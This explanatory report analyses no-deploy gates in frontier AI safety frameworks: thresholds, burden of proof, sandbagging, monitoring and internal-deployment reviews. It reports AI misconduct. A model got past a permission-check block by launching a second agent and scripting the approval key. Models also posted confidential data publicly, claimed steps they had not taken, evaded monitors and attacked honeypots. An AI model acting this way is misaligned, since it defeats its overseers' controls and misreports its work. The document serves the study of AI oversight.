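# No-deploy gates in frontier AI safety frameworks: how they work and when they bind

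## What a no-deploy gate is and what it would mean for one to bind

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It did so to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

A no-deploy gate is a rule under which an AI developer withholds a model until the model and the protections around it meet stated safety conditions. The gate may cover only release to the public and paying customers, or it may also cover use by selected partners and the developer's own staff.

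No-deploy gates are part of safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. These gates don't address much smaller harms, such as a chatbot insulting its users or getting tax law wrong.

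A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in the framework, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give someone with one introductory biology course real help in making a biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who gets access, or security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Residual risk is the risk left after the developer accounts for the safeguards.

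### From test result to release decision

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the core of frontier AI safety frameworks as "if-then commitments", in which a developer names in advance the action it will take if a model reaches a threshold. To carry out such a commitment, the developer evaluates the model, compares the results with its thresholds, applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk, decides, and publishes.

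Testing has to come early and often, because a developer that tests only the finished model may find that it has already built something it cannot safely store. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that danger point were 6 units, the tests would trigger at 1 unit. A model that fell just below the threshold at 0.99 units would be tested again at about 3.96, where it would trigger the tests while still below the danger point. This margin is reliable only if dangerous ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and the testers manage to draw out what the model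 can really do.

When developers compare a model with the threshold, they try to assess it at its most dangerous. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to testing versions that it had trained further for the misuse in question, with no protections in place. Anthropic counted any ability that could be brought out by extra work costing less than 1% of the training budget. It reasoned that someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its trained refusals for less than that.

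If a model stays below every threshold, the developer releases it under ordinary safety practice. The gate can first block deployment when a model crosses a threshold, and the developer then holds the model until the safeguards for that threshold exist.

Once the safeguards exist, the developer tests the model again with them switched on. In 2023, OpenAI's method was to rerun the same evaluations and score the protected model as low, medium, high or critical; only a model at "medium" or below could be deployed. Anthropic planned to have world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours per topic trying to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards passed only if the experts failed. The gate can also block deployment at this stage, if the safeguards don't work well enough. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties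 might itself count as an effective mitigation, so a model refused general release may still be allowed a more limited one.

Once the scores are in, a person still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That person can refuse a release despite acceptable scores, or wrongly approve one on thin evidence. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating these judgements before release.

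Companies tend to publish evaluation results last, and what they publish can leave out the most interesting cases. In 2023, Anthropic promised to share evaluation results "after model deployment where possible". That wording covers models a company releases, but it doesn't commit the company to telling outsiders about a model it held back, or how close the decision was.

### Decisions that resemble a gate

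A halt to training stops the developer from building a model, whereas a no-deploy gate lets it finish the model but not release it. The early frameworks set separate conditions for the two. Anthropic made training conditional mainly on security against theft, and deployment on protections against misuse. OpenAI allowed itself to continue developing a model that scored "high" with safeguards in place, one step above the limit for release, so it could spend months improving a model it was not allowed to release.

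News reports easily confuse halts to training with halts to release. When Anthropic paused releases in November 2026, it also delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. An earlier pause in training did follow incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described two, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. Neither halt to training is much evidence of whether the company's release gate works.

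Withdrawal applies to a model that customers already have. Anthropic's 2023 plan was that if it discovered it had underestimated a released model, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for a safety emergency. It expected not to need to pull the model in most cases. Withdrawal is a weaker remedy than a gate because misuse may already have happened, customers have come to depend on the product, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

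Companies also postpone launches because a model is slow, expensive or full of bugs. Outsiders can mistake such a delay for a gate closing, and the company may be willing to leave that impression uncorrected. When a gate is the cause, one can point to the written condition in the framework that blocks deployment and name the finding that would allow it.

### Where the idea came from

The research organisation METR, then named ARC Evals, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. Anthropic modelled the policy's tiers loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to comply with its safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British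 government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the flat rule about "medium" scores. It was still restating that rule in February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), two months before it issued a new version of the framework. Google DeepMind (2024) was more tentative. If a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the framework exploratory and wrote that safeguard plans should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks.

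At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to proceed only if it assessed that residual risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

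That is a plainly stated no-deploy gate, but the provisions around it are weaker. The commitments are voluntary. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and assesses its own models against them. Companies may also let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the change publicly.

Signing did not always lead to a written gate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and both in only six. Cohere, one of the original sixteen signatories, had neither by METR's count.

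### What it takes for a gate to bind

A gate binds if it keeps a model back at a moment when the developer would rather release it. Three tests help to tell whether a given gate would do that:

1. The developer fixes the condition before it knows the result.
2. The person who wants the release cannot waive the condition alone.
3. Somebody would notice a breach, and the breach would cost the company something.

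The tests are needed because a framework is mostly a promise that a company makes to itself. Only the recipient of a promise can release the promiser from it, so a developer that writes its own gate can release itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. If a gate fails all three tests, holding the model back still depends almost entirely on the developer's willingness.

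Timing makes this worse. A company gives up almost nothing by writing the rule while no model is near the threshold. Following the rule is harder later, when the company has paid for the training run, customers are waiting and a rival may already have launched. Because the company wrote the rule, it can then reinterpret, waive or rewrite it.

Reinterpretation is the easiest of these because the tests are seldom clear. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model tripped a test before the safeguards were ready, then analyse whether the test had been "overly conservative". If so, it would write new tests, put the change through its board and carry on. That is reasonable while the science is immature, but it also lets the company avoid the limit it set. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than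 it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic says that it applied the safeguards anyway. With evidence this ambiguous, however, it could have defended the opposite choice almost as easily, and a reader of the framework could not have called that a breach.

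Someone with enough authority can waive a gate even when its wording is clear. OpenAI's 2023 rule on "medium" scores sounds absolute, but the chief executive or a designee was the default decision-maker on everything, including changes to the scores. An internal advisory group made recommendations and could not "filibuster". The board could reverse a decision, which is a real check if it reviews the case in time and is willing to overrule the chief executive.

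Some revisions to a gate are clearly justified. Anthropic compared its first policy to building an aeroplane in flight, and rules for systems that nobody had yet built were always going to need correction. In February 2026 the company restructured its policy, in part because it judged that the requirements at the higher levels would be very hard for a single company to meet. It explained its reasons openly, but the episode confirms that a company can change the terms of its own promise when they become too demanding. A gate's threshold is therefore fixed in advance only if the board cannot move it just after a bad result. The company can still revise the rule for later models.

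A breach must be both noticeable and damaging to the company because the company weighs what it loses by keeping the rule against what it can expect to lose by breaking it. Leaving aside its own wish to avoid a catastrophe, the company does better by keeping the rule only if *p* × *B* is greater than *H*, where *H* is what it loses by holding back the model, *B* is what it would lose if someone noticed a breach, and *p* is the chance that someone would notice. A large penalty achieves little if *p* is close to zero, and *p* is probably low for most frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that public information on compliance is scarce, that no standardised external audits exist, and that one study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments found they were fulfilled unevenly.

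A promise to oneself can still change what a company does in the months before a launch, when it can still reassign engineers and money. Anthropic intended its policy as an "internal forcing function" and credits it with helping to produce better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which were part of the stricter safeguards it activated in May 2025. The 2023 policy also committed the company to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, a direct attempt to reduce *H*. The evidence that the policy worked comes from Anthropic itself, and from a case where it says the safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost. Anthropic adds that this may not remain true at higher levels of capability, where a gate would have to stop the release of a model that no available safeguard could make safe.

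## The condition that closes the gate

Every no-deploy gate contains a sentence that states what must be true before a model can be deployed. The verb shows whether the company has committed itself to anything, and the surrounding words show how much discretion it has kept. In "we will not deploy until the risk is acceptable," the phrase "will not deploy" is strict, but "acceptable" leaves the condition almost entirely undefined.

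### What the current frameworks oblige companies to do

OpenAI works under two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is company policy and sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical one creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

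Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that another upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyberattack ability.

Three other large developers updated their frameworks in 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its *Frontier AI Framework*, on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The table's condition for Google DeepMind follows the summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* by ConductAtlas,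 a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The wording for Meta comes from version 1.1 of the *Frontier AI Framework*.

| Framework | Trigger | Operative words | What they oblige |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (15 April 2025) | High capability | "won't deploy" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Hold the model until OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough |
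| The same | Critical capability | "halt further development" | Stop building until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026) | Residual risk above "acceptable" levels | "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds mitigations | Hold the model until the risk falls to a level OpenAI accepts |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | A "highly capable" model, in two situations that depend on competitors | "will delay" development and deployment "as needed" | Delay, in those two situations only |
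| The same | Other cases | "would strongly consider pausing" | Think about a pause |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Capability levels that could bring severe risk | No broad deployment until an internal body approves a safety case (ConductAtlas) | Hold general release until that approval |
| Meta, version 2 (8 April 2026) | Catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control | In version 1.1: "we will stop development" | Under version 1.1, stop building if Meta could not mitigate a critical risk |

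OpenAI's rule for High capabilities uses a firm verb, but the word "sufficiently" makes it vague. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but warns readers not to treat these as "a definitive checklist". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because releasing a High model with no safeguards at all would plainly break the rule. But if OpenAI had some safeguards, an outsider could not tell how weak they would have to be to break it.

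Anthropic has moved furthest from a plain gate. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only if it is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it can automate AI research, and only in certain competitive situations. For a model that could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, the company promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are today, but doesn't separately promise to hold the model back. Releasing such a model without the protections would still violate the policy.

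The reasoning behind a release has also changed. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. A limit on risk alone would block a very dangerous model however useful it was. Weighing risks against benefits can allow a company to release a more useful model at a higher level of risk, and Anthropic, which profits from its models, makes that judgment itself.

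Meta's old wording had a different weakness. Its commitment that it "will stop" was absolute, but applied only to a critical risk that Meta could not mitigate. Engineers can nearly always believe that another month of work will fix a problem, and as long as they do, the condition is not met.

A promise to "strongly consider" a pause obliges a company to discuss one, and outsiders wouldn't know whether it did. A statement that the company "may consider" a pause doesn't oblige it even to have the discussion.

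### How twelve frameworks scored

Hedged verbs of this kind are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 on each of 65 criteria, covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. It adapted the criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave some more weight than others. For each score, it quotes the relevant passage and gives reasons.

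Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting provisions their competitors have already written.

Copying would help least in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that matters most to a gate. This is where a company sets out how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. Even the imaginary company would have scored only 39% here, the lowest of the four areas. No real company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The companies' thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable.

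Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A framework can therefore contain a condition for halting deployment and still leave the company free to do as it likes when a model meets that condition. This helps explain why METR found such conditions in nine of twelve frameworks while Stelling and colleagues found so little that companies could be held to.

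Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. But it means that outsiders can't assess the safeguards until the danger already exists.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with careful habits and a vague document would score badly. They also rest on the scorers' judgement, and they record whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. Some are out of date. Anthropic received its 34% before it restructured its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also since issued new versions.

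### What a drafter has to choose

A no-deploy gate can depend on a model's capabilities or on the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses both. A High capability requires safeguards, and whether the model can be deployed then depends on the remaining risk.

Testers can measure capability months before a launch, without guessing how attackers will behave. But a developer can't use a capability score to judge when the safeguards are good enough to open the gate. That requires an estimate of residual risk, which is also what the public has reason to care about. To estimate residual risk, the developer must combine several uncertain estimates, such as how often the safeguards fail, how many people will try to get round them, and how much the model would help those who succeed. If the developer multiplies these three estimates and each is half its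 true value, the real risk is eight times the calculated risk.

Stelling and colleagues recommend tying a measure of a model's danger to a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must reach their own threshold, and if they can't, the developer pauses. As a hypothetical example, if a model answers 60% of a set of expert virology questions correctly, skilled testers must fail to get a usable answer out of the protected version in 200 hours. People could dispute both numbers when the company set them, but would have far less room to do so after a test.

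A drafter also needs to set a fixed baseline for measuring the model's help. OpenAI compares its models' help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For the most advanced biological threats, Anthropic's example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each release would raise the baseline for the next one. A model could then be extremely dangerous and still look harmless because it added little to what its predecessor offered.

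The next choice is between a fixed test and an argued case. With a fixed test, the developer sets the test and the failing score in advance. With an argued case, often called a safety case, the developer must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. It might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards would contain it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

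Anthropic began with fixed tests and dropped them in October 2024. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. It now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. This is a serious defect in a gate, because the developer both writes the argument and judges it. A drafter can combine the two methods so that a bad result on a fixed test blocks deployment automatically, while a developer with a good result must still argue that the model is safe.

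The last choice is whether to specify the safeguards now or later. Companies have good reasons to wait, since they may not know what will work against a model that nobody has built. Anthropic's first policy left its higher safety levels largely undefined. In March 2025, the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. When it restructured the policy in 2026, Anthropic admitted that it could have defined the higher levels in ways that made compliance easy, but said that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Any company that specifies its safeguards later will be tempted to make them easy to meet, and some may not disclose it.

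OpenAI handled the same problem better on paper. In April 2025 it had not yet written the safeguards for Critical capabilities, so it made halting development the default until it did, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not made that update by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra might be at the Critical level. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still promised to "evolve" the framework. In the meantime it had drawn up stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI was therefore deciding what a Critical model required while it had a possible one in development, when it had the most to lose from a strict answer.

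### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters mainly when test results are unclear, because it then decides whether the model is released. Under a rule of "hold if danger is shown", the developer can release the model unless somebody produces evidence that it is dangerous. Under "hold unless danger is ruled out", the developer holds the model back until there is good evidence that it is safe.

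Take a hypothetical developer that puts the chance that its new model is dangerous at 20%, judging by earlier models and the size of the training run. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Now imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of the 200 dangerous models, the test catches 160 and misses 40. Of the 800 safe models, it clears 720 and wrongly flags 80. The test therefore clears 760 models, and 40 of those are dangerous:

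P(dangerous, given a clear result) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

Suppose a developer's model tests negative for danger, but the chance that it is dangerous is still above 2%. A rule that blocks release only after a positive test would let the developer release the model, while a rule that tolerates at most a 2% chance of danger would require the developer to withhold it.

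Under the 2% rule, this test cannot open the gate on its own, so the developer needs better evidence. A test that caught 93% of dangerous models would be enough. Adding a second test as good as the first would also be enough, if the two tests' errors were independent. Only 8 of the 656 models that passed both tests would then be dangerous, or about 1.2%. But test errors are rarely independent. If the first team missed a dangerous ability because nobody knew how to draw it out of the model, a second team using the same methods will probably miss it too.

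Stricter rules hold back more safe models. A developer that used one test and released everything it cleared would delay 80 safe models in the thousand and release 40 dangerous ones. If it required models to pass both of two independent tests, it would delay 152 safe models and release 8 dangerous ones. Delaying 72 more safe models to prevent 32 dangerous releases seems worthwhile if "dangerous" has the meaning these frameworks give it, though it will seem less so to a company whose rival is about to launch.

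The starting estimate is the easiest part of this calculation to skew, and it is hard to check. If the developer had begun at 8% instead of 20%, a single clear result would have brought the chance of danger down to 1.9% and opened the gate. A drafter who uses a numerical tolerance should therefore require the developer to record its starting estimate, with reasons, before it sees the test results.

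Companies that publish frameworks have sometimes taken on the burden of proof themselves, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards even though test results were ambiguous. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reports that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra in August 2026, and by 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

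OpenAI's sentence, however, describes what the company has done and doesn't promise that it will do the same next time. Changing "we have treated" to "we will treat" could fix that. The rule would still need a number or some other standard of proof, because nobody can rule out danger completely. "Cannot rule out" would hold back every model forever if taken literally, and unless the company means it that way, it can decide each time how much doubt is too much.

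### Why the results are often unclear

Anthropic's quick biology tests can only rule danger out, so they stopped being informative once models began to score well on them. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen won't guide a novice through the whole process, but a high score doesn't prove that a novice with the model's help could make a weapon. Anthropic calls the range between ruling out the danger and proving it a "zone of ambiguity".

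Even an extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, so it can remain unclear for a long time whether a model is dangerous. Under a "hold if danger is shown" rule, the developer could release the model during that time without stronger safeguards. Because Anthropic was uncertain, it also had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

A threshold can be unclear because of its definition as well as its tests. One example is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which largely determines which models count as "highly capable" and so when the company's promises to delay can apply at all. A model crosses it if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, to about twice the normal rate, for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic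 changed how it measures this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it down by as much. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of a runaway acceleration and had "proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the change for that reason or because it was convenient.

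OpenAI requires more before it calls self-improvement Critical. One of its two measures is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. A developer could confirm it only after months of acceleration, so a gate that depended on it alone would close late. The other measure, an AI research scientist better than any human, is meant to give earlier warning.

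Weak elicitation makes the problem worse. Elicitation means drawing out the full extent of what a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more time or extra training. OpenAI tries to test its models at their most dangerous, but it treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in real use.

A lower bound on a model's capabilities can show that the model is dangerous, but to show that it is safe, the developer must add a margin for whatever the testers missed. Nobody knows how big that margin should be. In 2024, Anthropic removed its sixfold buffer and its 1% standard for elicitation from its policy, partly because the science was too immature to support a precise figure. It replaced them with a more general duty to match the effort that attackers would make, so if the company underestimates that effort, it will also underestimate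 what the model can do.

Test results may also be unreliable if a model can distinguish a test from real use. The model may behave better during the test, or it may deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic now expects to meet its own standard for the risk of sabotage by AI systems but won't guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a model does sandbag, OpenAI suggests finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

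OpenAI's own results show how hard such tests are to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built "honeypot" tests, in which a model given a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the planted targets in 56% of tests when its normal protections were off, while Astra never did. Astra could be much better behaved, or it could be better at recognising a honeypot, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

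In the worked example, suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do. The test now misses those 100 models and 20 of the other 100 dangerous models, so it clears 840 models, of which 120 are dangerous. A model that passes then has a 14.3% chance of being dangerous, not far below the 20% chance before the test. Running the test again would barely help, because the models that hid the first time would hide again.

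Some thresholds may be impossible to observe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a top tier for loss of control in which a model is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" its evasion of human control. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and may rewrite them. But a rule that blocks deployment only when danger is shown would almost never stop such a model, because the ability that makes it dangerous also lets it evade the test. The developer would have to base the decision to hold it on indirect evidence, such as its general skill or signs of deception in weaker versions.

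### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

This ambiguity matters more because the people interpreting the results have something to lose. OpenAI said that meeting stricter security standards for its research in the summer of 2026 took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. The Hugging Face break-in caused much of this, but the finding about Astra led to further monitoring, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused eleven days later.

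A company that expects costs like these has a reason to avoid finding that a model crosses the threshold. Without lying, it can call for one more study, prefer the more reassuring of two readings, or give the testers too little time. Under "hold if danger is shown", poor testing also lets the company release more models. If the test in the worked example caught only half of the dangerous models instead of 80%, it would clear 820 of the 1,000 models instead of 760, and the additional 60 would all be dangerous. Under "hold unless danger is ruled out", a model that passed this weaker test would still have a 12% chance of being dangerous, so the company would have to improve the test before it could release anything. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore gives it a commercial reason to test well, which is probably the best argument for doing so.

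OpenAI did declare Astra over the threshold, so companies don't always follow the incentive. But Axios and others were reporting at the time on models that had escaped their test environments, and a company under less scrutiny might have decided differently. The public record also makes companies' behaviour look better than it is, because outsiders hear about the thresholds that companies declare crossed but seldom about close cases that companies quietly resolved in their own favour.

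A drafter can weaken the incentive by making each declaration less burdensome. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes, a model at one of these levels triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards before it reaches the critical level. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. By the time a company has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, it may already have done much of the work that the declaration requires. But a company may leave a model at an intermediate level long after the evidence points to the next one, so a drafter needs to state how long a model may stay there before the company must treat it as over the critical threshold.

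## Which uses of a model the gate covers

Even a strict condition has no effect on uses of a model that the gate doesn't cover. Developers usually promise not to "deploy" a model until it is safe. That word can cover more than putting the model on sale, which is how most readers would take it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them a reader could take "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. If a drafter leaves the word undefined, the company can choose a reading later, when the narrow one may be convenient.

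If a gate covers only general release, the company can still let its staff and systems use the model. It can also give the model to contractors and testers, offer it to selected customers, or change a model already on sale. The company may even be able to publish the weights, depending on how the framework defines release.

### Internal deployment

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued for gating internal deployment. They pointed out that a model used inside an AI company may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Staff may also use the model for the company's own research, including developing its successor.

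Stix and colleagues described two ways this could go badly wrong. The company might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. Or AI research might accelerate so much inside one company that a few people gain enormous power before anyone outside notices. They thought commercial incentives made this more urgent. AI researchers are the scarcest labour these companies have, so a company that automates their work can pull further ahead, and may then prefer to keep its best models to itself.

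They recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment and test models for scheming before staff use them. They proposed rules on who may use a model and for what, a board and a technical team to oversee that use, reports to selected staff and government agencies, and emergency plans made with governments. Testing for scheming alone wouldn't address the concentration of power, because a model that does exactly what its owners want could still help them gain power.

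The incidents reported since then look more like recklessness than scheming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. Anthropic's monitoring caught one early version getting around a block on running without permission checks. The model started a second agent with ordinary permissions, then wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent asked for permission. Very occasionally, the model also put confidential information on publicly accessible web pages to show it to staff. Anthropic found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals behind these incidents.

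Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers further cases, some on US government websites. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. So there is good evidence for gating internal use against reckless behaviour. There is much less evidence on scheming, though a model that schemed well would leave little evidence.

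An internal gate also has a drawback for safety, because staff learn a great deal about a model by using it. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview through monitored internal use, after its earlier tests had missed it. A company that barred all internal use until it had complete evidence would never get it. A workable gate would therefore open in stages, starting with a small group and limited permissions.

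### The internal gates that companies have reported

Anthropic introduced such a gate for Mythos Preview. With earlier models, staff could begin using a version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview's progress worried the company enough that for 24 hours it kept the model out of agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer by itself. A small group kept access while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments.

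The team checked whether the model would hide its abilities, whether it could evade safeguards, and whether it would try to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. They also replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

In the tests, the model was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging it, and it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't. But the team found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and staff got the model on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic published an account of what the team had looked for, but it didn't say how bad the findings would have had to be to keep the block in place.

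Anthropic later concluded that the 24 hours had put too little pressure on the model in long tasks, and that many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small sample. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 runs. The chance that 10,000 test runs reveal nothing is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the testers would need about 30,000 runs. If it occurred once in 500,000 runs, they would need about 1.5 million. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, so a day of testing could easily miss behaviour that staff would encounter within weeks.

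By August 2026, Anthropic had a more regular procedure, a "pre-internal-deployment review process" covered in section 2.18 of its *Risk Report* (2026). In the same report, it disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

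The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the review as short and consisting mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Anthropic first allowed limited use of Model 2 in places with better controls. Most or all of the evidence for these reviews comes from versions of the model saved earlier in training, which is a weakness if later training changes how the model behaves. thezvi notes that one could argue the main review should come before widespread internal use, since the danger may be greatest there.

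METR published its outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, more than two months after the news of Model 2. The scrutiny was limited, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

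OpenAI has given less detail about its gate. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the company's protections. "Blocking" presumably means that staff can't use the model until the evaluation is over. The overview doesn't specify what the evaluation measures, who runs it or what result would block the model's use.

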